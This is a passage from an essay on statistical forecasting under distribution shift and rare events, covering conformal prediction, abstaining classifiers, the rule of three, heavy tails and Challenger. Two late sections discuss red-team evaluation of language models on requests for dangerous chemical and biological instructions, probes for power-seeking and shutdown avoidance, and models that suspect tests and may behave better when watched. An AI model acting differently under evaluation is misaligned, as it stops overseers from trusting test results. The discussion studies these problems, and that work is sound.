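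Even with exchangeable patients, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets of 99 patients and over new patients. If patients are independent, the true coverage of one hospital's interval has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%, so one hospital might get 87% and another 93%. Coverage can also differ between groups of new patients. In an extreme case from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a model reaches 90% by being right about the 90% of the population it has memorized and wrong about everyone else. Doctors would prefer 90% for each kind of patient, but *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) notes that no method can achieve exactly this with finite data without further assumptions.

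### Reweighting old cases

If staff know how the mix of patients has changed, they can correct for it. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to weight each calibration error by a likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of patient is now, divided by how common it was before. When the number of feverish patients rises from 200 to 267 per thousand, each feverish patient's error gets a weight of 1.33 and every other patient's error gets 0.92. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift, but the ratio must be known or, as Gibbs and Candès write in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), "very accurately estimated". Estimating the ratio is easy for fever alone but becomes hard when a model has hundreds of inputs.

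Reweighting does not help when a new virus changes what a fever indicates but not how many patients have one, because all the ratios are then 1 and the hospital gets the same interval as before. Other researchers have developed versions for label shift, and *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also lists methods that guard against a range of possible shifts, though someone has to decide how wide that range should be.

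Barber and colleagues handle unknown changes by choosing the weights in advance, for example by making each patient's error count 1% less than the next one's. They then prove a limit on how much coverage can suffer. If the observations are independent,

loss of coverage ≤ 2(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ).

Here wᵢ is the i-th old patient's share of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new patient. The distance dᵢ is the total variation distance between the old patient's distribution and the new patient's. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The bound holds without exchangeability, but the hospital doesn't know the distances, so it still has to make an assumption about how fast things change.

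If the distance grows by no more than 0.0001 with each patient, the 1% discount keeps the loss below two percentage points. If everything changed suddenly k patients ago, the bound on the loss is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 patients and 5 after 300. Discounting old cases faster lowers this bound sooner but leaves fewer of them to learn from. If each error counts 10% less than the one after it, a 90% interval has to be infinitely wide.

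Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. With equal weights, intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of the outcomes, and coverage was lowest in the middle of the period, when transfers were more erratic. The 1% discount raised coverage to 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage with equal weights was 89.9%. This is strong evidence that the change over time caused the loss of coverage.

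The bound can be far too pessimistic. If the old errors take only separate values, such as whole numbers of days, and the new one can take any value, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) analyses an example of this sort and replaces the distance with one that compares only the chances that an error falls below each threshold. This gives an interval whose coverage is at least 90% in the limit of many observations. But Barber and colleagues state that no method could guarantee coverage without further assumptions when the new case has nothing in common with the old ones.

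### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès drop assumptions about the data altogether, but they need to see each outcome before making the next forecast. Their method keeps a working miss rate αₜ and uses it to set the next interval. If errₜ is 1 when the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a target of α = 0.1 and the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises αₜ by 0.0005.

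The proof that this works on any sequence is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and αₜ goes back up. If αₜ rises above 1, the interval is empty, which forces a miss and brings αₜ back down. So αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change equals γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, so that difference is bounded too. If αₜ starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the number of misses in T forecasts is within 181 of T/10. Over 10,000 forecasts, coverage must therefore be within about 1.8 percentage points of 90%, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

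Over 100 forecasts, however, being within 181 misses of the target guarantees nothing. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the interval becomes infinitely wide only after 23 misses in a row. The intervals could therefore miss on every trading day of a month-long financial crisis, and years of slightly wide intervals would then bring average coverage back to 90%. Long-run coverage is also a weak requirement in itself. A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage on any sequence by ignoring the data and repeatedly giving nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one.

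In practice the method does much better than that. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast how much stock prices would fluctuate from day to day. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, coverage fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis for intervals with a fixed α but stayed close to 90% for the adaptive ones. They averaged coverage over 500 trading days, though, so it could still have been poor in some months. They show only four of 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

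When conditions are stable, forcing coverage towards 90% makes correct intervals worse. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and always gives a perfect 90% interval will average 100,000 misses in a million forecasts, with a standard deviation of 300. Gibbs and Candès's rule must keep the number within 181 of 100,000, so it has to keep changing intervals that were already right.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when a method can guarantee long-run coverage on every sequence and still give good intervals on independent and identically distributed data. The guarantee requires the miss rate after T forecasts to be within κ/Tᵝ of the target, where κ is a constant and a larger β makes the rule stricter. If β is at most 1/2, one method can obey the rule and, on independent and identically distributed data, come as close to perfect intervals as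 split conformal prediction does, up to a constant factor, but no method can do both if β is above 1/2. The paper's method uses the split conformal interval and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to break the rule.

This is probably the best available answer for someone who does not know whether conditions are stable, but it gives little protection in a short crisis. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1, the method can be 100 misses over its target after 10,000 forecasts, so a 20-day crisis might not trigger the override.

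### Learning when not to answer

An infinitely wide interval amounts to a refusal to forecast. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier allowed to refuse explicitly can have a guarantee on new cases of any kind, including ones an adversary has picked. The learner gets labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled examples from the new ones. The same rule, from a known set of candidates, must determine the correct labels under both the old and the new conditions.

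Suppose a blood test result is normal within some range, and the learner has to find the range from examples. In the examples, readings between 3.6 and 4.9 were normal, and readings of 3.0 and 5.8 were not. Every range that fits these examples includes 4.2 and excludes 6.5, so the learner can classify the first as normal and the second as abnormal. Some of these ranges include 5.3 and others don't, so the learner should refuse to classify it.

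Refusing to answer wherever two candidate rules disagree can be excessive. If all the old readings were abnormal, a narrow normal range could lie in any gap between them, and the learner would have to refuse almost everything. The method needs unlabelled new cases to avoid this. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a rule h that fits the old examples. It then looks for another rule that agrees with h on them but disagrees with it on a substantial share of the new cases, and refuses wherever the two differ. It repeats the search until no such rule is left. The true rule is one of the candidates and agrees with h on the old examples, so if h were wrong about many of the cases not yet refused, the search would not have stopped.

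The learner refuses some familiar cases that an ordinary learner would have answered, and it needs more examples. How many it needs depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the set of rules is. With n old and n new examples, errors on new cases plus refusals of familiar ones shrink roughly like √(d/n), whereas errors without any shift shrink faster, like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no learner can do better than √(d/n) when there is a shift. For d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, their theorem guarantees that the learner refuses at most about 3.4% of familiar cases and gets at most about 6.8% of new cases wrong. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the limit on errors is above 50%, which makes the guarantee worthless, although the algorithm may do much better than the guarantee.

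The other drawback is that the learner refuses unfamiliar cases, and there is no general limit on how many. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that this is because the old and new conditions may be too different. The share of new cases refused is at most the share of familiar cases refused plus the total variation distance between the old inputs and the new ones. When the only input is fever and the share of feverish patients rises from 20% to 26.7%, this distance adds at most 6.7 percentage points. If none of the new cases resemble the old ones, the distance is 1, and the learner may refuse them all. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) instead charges a fixed cost for each refusal, which suits a hospital that knows what it costs to have a doctor look at the case.

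"Arbitrary shift" here means an arbitrary change in the inputs. Suppose every patient with a certain pattern of symptoms used to have sepsis, but a new virus now produces the same pattern. The inputs look the same as before, so the learner will not refuse to predict, and it will confidently misdiagnose patients with the virus as having sepsis. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly state that their model assumes this does not happen.

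### Noisy labels and sequences of decisions

Later work has relaxed the requirement that some rule fits perfectly. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, consider the candidate rule that does best on the old and new labels together. Apart from a small term that shrinks with more data, they limit errors on accepted cases to

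λ_new + (λ_old + opt)/η,

where λ_new and λ_old are that rule's error rates on the new and old cases, opt is the lowest error rate any candidate achieves on the old cases, and η is the share of familiar cases the learner may refuse. If λ_old and opt are both 0.5%, allowing 20% refusals makes the second term 5%. Allowing only 1% makes it 100%, so the guarantee disappears. Refusals are therefore expensive as soon as the labels contain a little noise.

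Their algorithm also runs much faster than earlier ones on some basic kinds of rule, such as "fever and low blood pressure, or confusion and a fast pulse". To get this speed, they assume that the old inputs follow a known distribution, but they still put no restriction on the new inputs.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studies learners that may reject the whole set of new cases when they detect a shift. He removes one term from the standard limit on their errors, but the limit still includes λ, the error of the best single rule on the old and new labels combined. Nobody can generally estimate λ without labels from the new conditions, and earlier work proved that no guarantee can avoid it in the worst case. Hume's problem therefore returns, because however many unlabelled patients the hospital examines, it still has to assume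 that some rule works both before and after the change.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends refusal to sequences of actions. The learner imitates an expert, such as a driver. It has records of situations and the expert's actions from the old environment, but only of situations from the new one. It keeps a small set of "validator" policies that all fit the expert's recorded actions, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently from the policy in use.

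The proof that a small panel is enough uses the same reasoning about ranks as conformal prediction. If 100 policies are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that a particular one objects before all the others is at most 1 in 100. A result from game theory turns this into a guarantee for whichever policy the expert follows. Exchangeability holds here without any assumption about the world, because the algorithm draws the policies itself. But the guarantee covers only what happens before the stop, so a self-driving car that halted in the fast lane of a motorway could satisfy it.

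### Does anything warn of what a model leaves out?

Fauriat's claim that error bars do not include omitted possibilities challenges all these methods. He uses "frame" for the variables, categories and kinds of model that an analyst chooses before calculating anything. Before 2008, he writes, financial risk models did not give a wide interval for mortgages in different regions failing together, because they did not contain that scenario. In his view, checking the frame with a second procedure would not solve the problem, because that procedure would have its own frame. According to the paper, a language model, Anthropic's Claude, generated its prose. Fauriat chose the direction of the argument, stands by the final text, and acknowledges the irony of using such a tool to warn against automated reasoning.

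Taken literally, the claim is too strong for conformal intervals. Suppose the hospital's model ignores the fact that few patients go home at weekends. The calibration errors will still include the extra days, which will widen the interval even if nobody has thought of weekends. The interval cannot account for a cause that had no effect on the calibration patients, or for one that has since become more important. Fauriat accepts that conformal prediction is valid for conditions like those of the calibration data, but his real objection is that it cannot guarantee that those conditions still hold.

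Detectors of unfamiliar inputs sometimes flag kinds of input that nobody specified in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and then gave it a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that compares old and new inputs without using labels refused mostly capitals, although its training data contained none. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) built on Rejectron to create a statistical test of whether a shift is likely to do harm. Fauriat calls this kind of detection a "within-frame proxy", and he is right that it depends on what someone decided to measure. The capitals could be detected because their pixels differ from those of lower-case letters, but a detector that measures only the number of fevers would miss a virus that leaves that number unchanged.

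Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task, has a similar limit. Rejectron and the validator panels search for rules that fit the old data but conflict on the new data, so they can reveal uncertainty that a single model would not show. But they search only among the candidate rules they are given. If 100 models all learn from the fever records that 40% of feverish patients have sepsis, they will still agree on that figure after the virus arrives, even if it is no longer correct.

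A forecaster can also reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the hypotheses on her list is true. Suppose she gives 99% to the fever model, under which 40% of feverish patients have sepsis, and 1% to a catch-all under which any rate is equally likely. Before the virus arrives, the catch-all raises her forecast for a feverish patient only from 40% to 40.1%. But if only three of the next 30 feverish patients have sepsis, the probability of the catch-all rises from 1% to 55%.

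Fauriat accepts that people can discover what their frame left out. He recommends exploring where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, listening to outside critics, and deliberately considering a wider range of outcomes when the stakes are high, but he holds that no formula can determine how much wider that range should be. For example, had the forecaster given the catch-all one chance in a million instead of 1%, the same 30 patients would have raised its probability to only about 0.01%, and she could not have determined from the fever records which figure to choose.

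## What a record without failures says about rare events

Even a forecaster who knows exactly which event worries her may have no example of it in her records. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without injuring a bile duct cannot estimate the risk by dividing injuries by operations, since that would give zero. For such cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. After n cases without the event, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, which is 1% for this surgeon.

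### The rule of three

If each operation independently carries a risk p, the chance of n operations without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is already good at 30 operations, where the exact limit is 9.5% and the formula gives 10%.

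A surgeon whose true risk was above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of performing 300 operations without an injury. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that her risk is below 1%, because that claim needs a prior. Laplace's uniform prior does give a probability of about 95%, but his rule of succession puts the risk for her next patient at 1/302, about a third of the 1% upper limit.

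*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose an established operation kills 4% of patients and a new one has killed none of the first 50. A hospital that takes the upper limit of 6% as the new operation's risk will keep the old one, though Laplace's rule puts the new one's risk at about 2%. The paper recommends a prior based on everything the hospital knows, including how similar operations have turned out.

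### Miles driven and hours flown

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. If each mile is treated as a trial, the distance is 3 divided by the death rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need 400 years.

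In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and asked why there should be only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about five months. He is right that the time needed depends on the size of the fleet, but a company would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before knowing whether they were safe.

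Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless cars have covered 270 million miles. That is nearly the distance in RAND's calculation, but the calculation applies only if nobody died. Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rates. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had. It puts the reduction at 95%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three observed. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, so the record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive on an unmapped mountain road.

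RAND's calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same for all 275 million miles. In the exchange with Jones, the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini agreed that this is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, since a claim that lacks enough evidence even when all the miles driven before a change count will also lack it in practice.

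Engineers have some reason to think a car is safe before its first test drive. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore combines road tests with earlier evidence, such as the verification of a simple emergency-braking system. Suppose engineers are 90% sure in advance that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. To be cautious, they assign that 90% to a rate of exactly a tenth and the other 10% to a rate just above the human one, where it is hardest to rule out. They will then be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver after 76 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million needed without the earlier evidence. They had most of that confidence before the road tests began. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops the method further and finds that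 even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Regulators commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement is not excessive. By the rule of three, showing that the software meets it by testing a single copy would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

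Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem. If a program fails at a constant unknown rate λ, the chance that it runs for time t without failing is exp(−λt). Starting with all values of λ equally likely, and given that the program has already run for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t is

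t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another thousand without one, just as Laplace's rule gave the chicken an even chance of another thousand feedings after its first thousand. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure has to observe a billion such hours first, unless she starts with a strong and well-founded belief that the program is reliable.

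The good reputation of a company's methods is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If its last five products all met the standard, the rule of succession gives only a 6/7 probability that the sixth will too, and even that assumes the new product is like the old ones. Fixing faults as they turn up has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures less than quadrupled. Each repair may also introduce a new fault.

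*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

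Having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output can reduce the testing needed only if the versions rarely fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as this method was meant to save.

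They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested on them quickly. A program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulated testing can now be very extensive. They think the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

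### Bell curves and heavy tails

The rule of three puts an upper limit on how often an event is likely to happen, but not on how severe it will be. To estimate severity, a forecaster needs the distribution of event sizes, and the result can depend heavily on which curve they choose. A heavy-tailed distribution makes extreme values far more likely than a bell curve does. The table compares a bell curve with Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve often used for financial returns. Both have the same mean and standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

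| Standard deviations above the mean | Chance under the bell curve | Chance under the heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| More than 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| More than 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 617 |
| More than 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 |

At two standard deviations the curves give nearly the same probability, with the heavy-tailed one slightly lower. An analyst with 100 days of data would struggle to tell them apart. But a five-standard-deviation day comes once in almost 14,000 years of trading under the bell curve and once in two and a half years under the heavy-tailed curve, a difference that cost some investment funds heavily in August 2007. The heavy-tailed curve also gives a 13% chance that a day beyond five standard deviations will be beyond ten, while under the bell curve that chance is practically zero.

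Heavier tails than this can make an average misleading. Suppose an insurer's losses are always at least 1, and the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.1). The true average loss is 11, and half of it comes from losses above 1,000, which make up only one loss in 2,000. A record of 500 losses has a 78% chance of containing no loss above 1,000. The average in such a record is about 5.5, half the true figure, and it may look steady for years. If the next loss is 10,000, the average jumps to about 25.

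The spread of the insurer's records is an unreliable guide to how uncertain their average is. This distribution has infinite variance, but any finite record has a finite variance, so the usual formula will produce a plausible margin of error. Between large losses, that margin shrinks as data accumulate.

### Extrapolating the extremes

Extreme value theory deals with values beyond those in the record. Its main results resemble the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve whatever the quantities are. If the largest of n independent observations, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable pattern as n grows, that pattern must belong to one of three families. The Gumbel family arises from thin tails such as the bell curve's, the Fréchet family from heavy tails, and the Weibull family from quantities with an upper limit.

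A companion result concerns the amount by which observations exceed a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, and for large enough u,

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The number σ sets the scale. The shape ξ is positive for heavy tails and negative when there is an upper limit, and as ξ approaches zero the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). An engineer can estimate both numbers from the largest floods on record and then calculate the height of a flood larger than any of them.

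Suppose a river rises above five metres once a year on average, and σ is half a metre. The flood expected once in 1,000 years then reaches about 8.5 metres if ξ is 0 and about 12.5 metres if ξ is 0.2. With 60 floods on record, the standard error of ξ is about 0.13, so there may not be enough data to tell which value is right, and a flood wall built for the lower estimate would be about four metres too low if the higher one is correct.

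This calculation also treats the next thousand years as more draws from the same distribution. A new dam upstream would make past floods a poor guide to future ones, and a warming climate makes past weather a poor guide to future extremes. Even in a stable climate, the formula holds only above a high enough threshold, and we can't tell from the record whether the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded flood. Extreme value theory narrows the possible shapes to a small family, but we still have to assume that the family applies.

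### Taleb's black swans

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that calculations like these miss the most important events. He defined a black swan as an event that has an extreme impact and lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it. Afterwards, he wrote, people invent explanations that make it look predictable.

On this definition, whether something is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb retells Russell's story with a turkey, and remarks that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. He advises people in the turkey's position to stop trying to forecast such events and to limit the damage they can do. An investor, for example, could keep 85% to 90% of her money in the safest assets she can find, such as Treasury bills, and put the rest into speculative bets. She then doesn't need to predict a crash, because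 she can lose at most 15%. This assumes that Treasury bills will stay safe, which is also a forecast, though an easier one than the date of a crash.

Critics such as Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), object that people foresaw many of the standard examples of black swans. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were conceivable, since hijackers had apparently planned to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower in 1994. The economist Raghuram Rajan warned in 2005, three years before the financial crisis, that bankers' incentives encouraged them to take hidden risks of disaster. If a black swan has to be unimaginable beforehand, very few events qualify.

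Researchers can also estimate the odds of some of these events. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) fitted heavy-tailed curves to the death tolls of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They put the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September during that period at between 11% and 35%. Their data included the attack itself, so nobody could have made this estimate in 2000, but it suggests that an attack of that size was not extremely unlikely.

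Taleb accepts part of this. He says neither the financial crisis nor the Covid-19 pandemic was a black swan, because he considered both foreseeable and had written about the dangers himself. His more important reply is that knowing the odds of an event is not enough when its size has a heavy tail. In the insurer example, one analyst might think the exponent is 1.1 and another 1.2. They would put the chance of a loss above 10 at 7.9% and 6.3%, and if either is right, the other's expected Brier score on that question is worse by less than 0.0003. But the first would expect an average loss of 11 and the second 6. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score on yes-or-no questions and still set premiums so low that the company goes bankrupt.

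This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to ask forecasters about the size of events as well as their odds. But forecasting is still necessary, because a town that wants to be robust to floods has to decide whether to build its wall 8.5 or 12.5 metres high. Another reason the critics' examples are weaker than they look is that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the many that did not.

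### Forecasting what a language model will rarely do

Developers of language models have a version of the surgeon's problem. A model may refuse all of a thousand test requests for dangerous information, but it will receive billions of requests after release. By the rule of three, the thousand refusals are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 failures in every 100,000 such requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, get more information from the same thousand requests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refuses once might succeed on the ten-thousandth attempt. The researchers estimate each request's chance of succeeding, which they call its elicitation probability, p. They then use extreme value theory to forecast the highest p in a much larger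 set of requests.

The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Suppose, for illustration, that −ln p is 16 for the worst request in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. It halved when the number of requests rose tenfold, so extending the line gives 4 for the worst in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000. p therefore rises from about one in nine million for the worst request in 100 to 13.5% for the worst in 100,000.

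The main test used requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two versions of Claude and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of forecasts missed by no more than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. These large misses were on very small probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points.

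Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Its estimates of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. That error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had yet made the bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

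Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues studied repeated attempts at the same request in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly, because a few requests have an extremely small chance of success on each attempt. As with the insurer's losses, unusual cases dominate the average, so a good forecast depends on estimating the tail of the distribution accurately.

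Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to sets of requests a thousand times larger than the original. They think the forecasts could extend to billions of requests, but checking this would be too expensive. They also assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. This may stop being true after release, as attackers adapt to the model and people find new uses for it, so the researchers suggest repeating the forecast with live traffic.

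### When the model suspects a test

Test results have a further weakness that records from live traffic do not share, because a machine can respond to signs that it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which no number of repeated laboratory tests would have revealed.

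A language model can do this without being programmed to. It may infer from an artificial scenario or a suspiciously convenient temptation that it is being tested, and act accordingly. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

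Suppose a model with that habit passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If its suspicions did not affect its behaviour, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the 40 cases in which it mentioned no suspicion can show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to 7.5%. Even this limit is optimistic, because the model might suspect a test without mentioning it, and the 40 cases may differ from real use in other ways.

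A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it might consider this just as often with real users. If so, the tests would be more representative than the 96% figure suggests. Checking this would require comparing how often the model considers the possibility in tests and in real use, and measuring whether it acts differently when it does.

If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, and suspects this less often in real use, test cases and real ones are no longer exchangeable, even if the developer copies the test requests word for word from real users. The same request would then have a lower elicitation probability in the test than outside it. Jones and colleagues' method could still fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a billion requests, but the forecast would apply to a billion more test requests rather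 than a billion requests in real use.

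## Case histories and scored records of human forecasts

Space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. By the rule of three, the 24 earlier flights showed only that the risk per flight was probably below about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Both estimates were consistent with the flight record. Feynman remarked that on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A first loss on the 25th flight was nearly 800 times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

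### Challenger

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C), because no shuttle had flown in colder weather. They worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that seal the joints between a booster's segments. Hot gas had damaged O-rings or leaked past them on seven of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The temperature at launch was about 31°F (−1°C), roughly 22°F colder than at any earlier launch.

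According to the Rogers Commission inquiry, the managers looked for an effect of temperature only among the flights with O-ring trouble. These seven flights took place at 53°F to 75°F. The coldest and warmest each had two affected rings and the others had one, so the correlation between temperature and damage was only 0.02.

The 16 flights without O-ring trouble all flew at 66°F or above. Of the 23 flights in total, all four below 65°F had trouble, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be a 0.4% chance that the seven affected flights included the four coldest. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it uses a dividing line picked after looking at the data.

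Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, avoided the dividing line by fitting a curve to all 23 flights. If p is the chance of trouble in any one of the six main O-rings and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

This gives an average of 0.8 affected rings out of six per flight at 60°F and 4.9 at 31°F, although with so few flights the 90% interval at 31°F runs from about 1.4 to 5.9. They then estimated how often damage to a ring would lead to a disaster, and concluded that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut the probability to about 2%.

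The reanalysis benefits from hindsight, since the authors knew that temperature was the variable to study. It also assumes that a curve fitted between 53°F and 81°F continues down to 31°F, and there were no flights at those lower temperatures to check this against. But Thiokol had tested the rubber in 1985. When the metal pressing on an O-ring moved away slightly, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes. These tests make it reasonable to believe that the risk kept rising as the temperature fell below 53°F, but they don't establish the exact figure of 13%. Launching meant assuming that the joints would work at 31°F as they had in warmer weather, which the engineers had specifically questioned.

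### Long-Term Capital Management and August 2007

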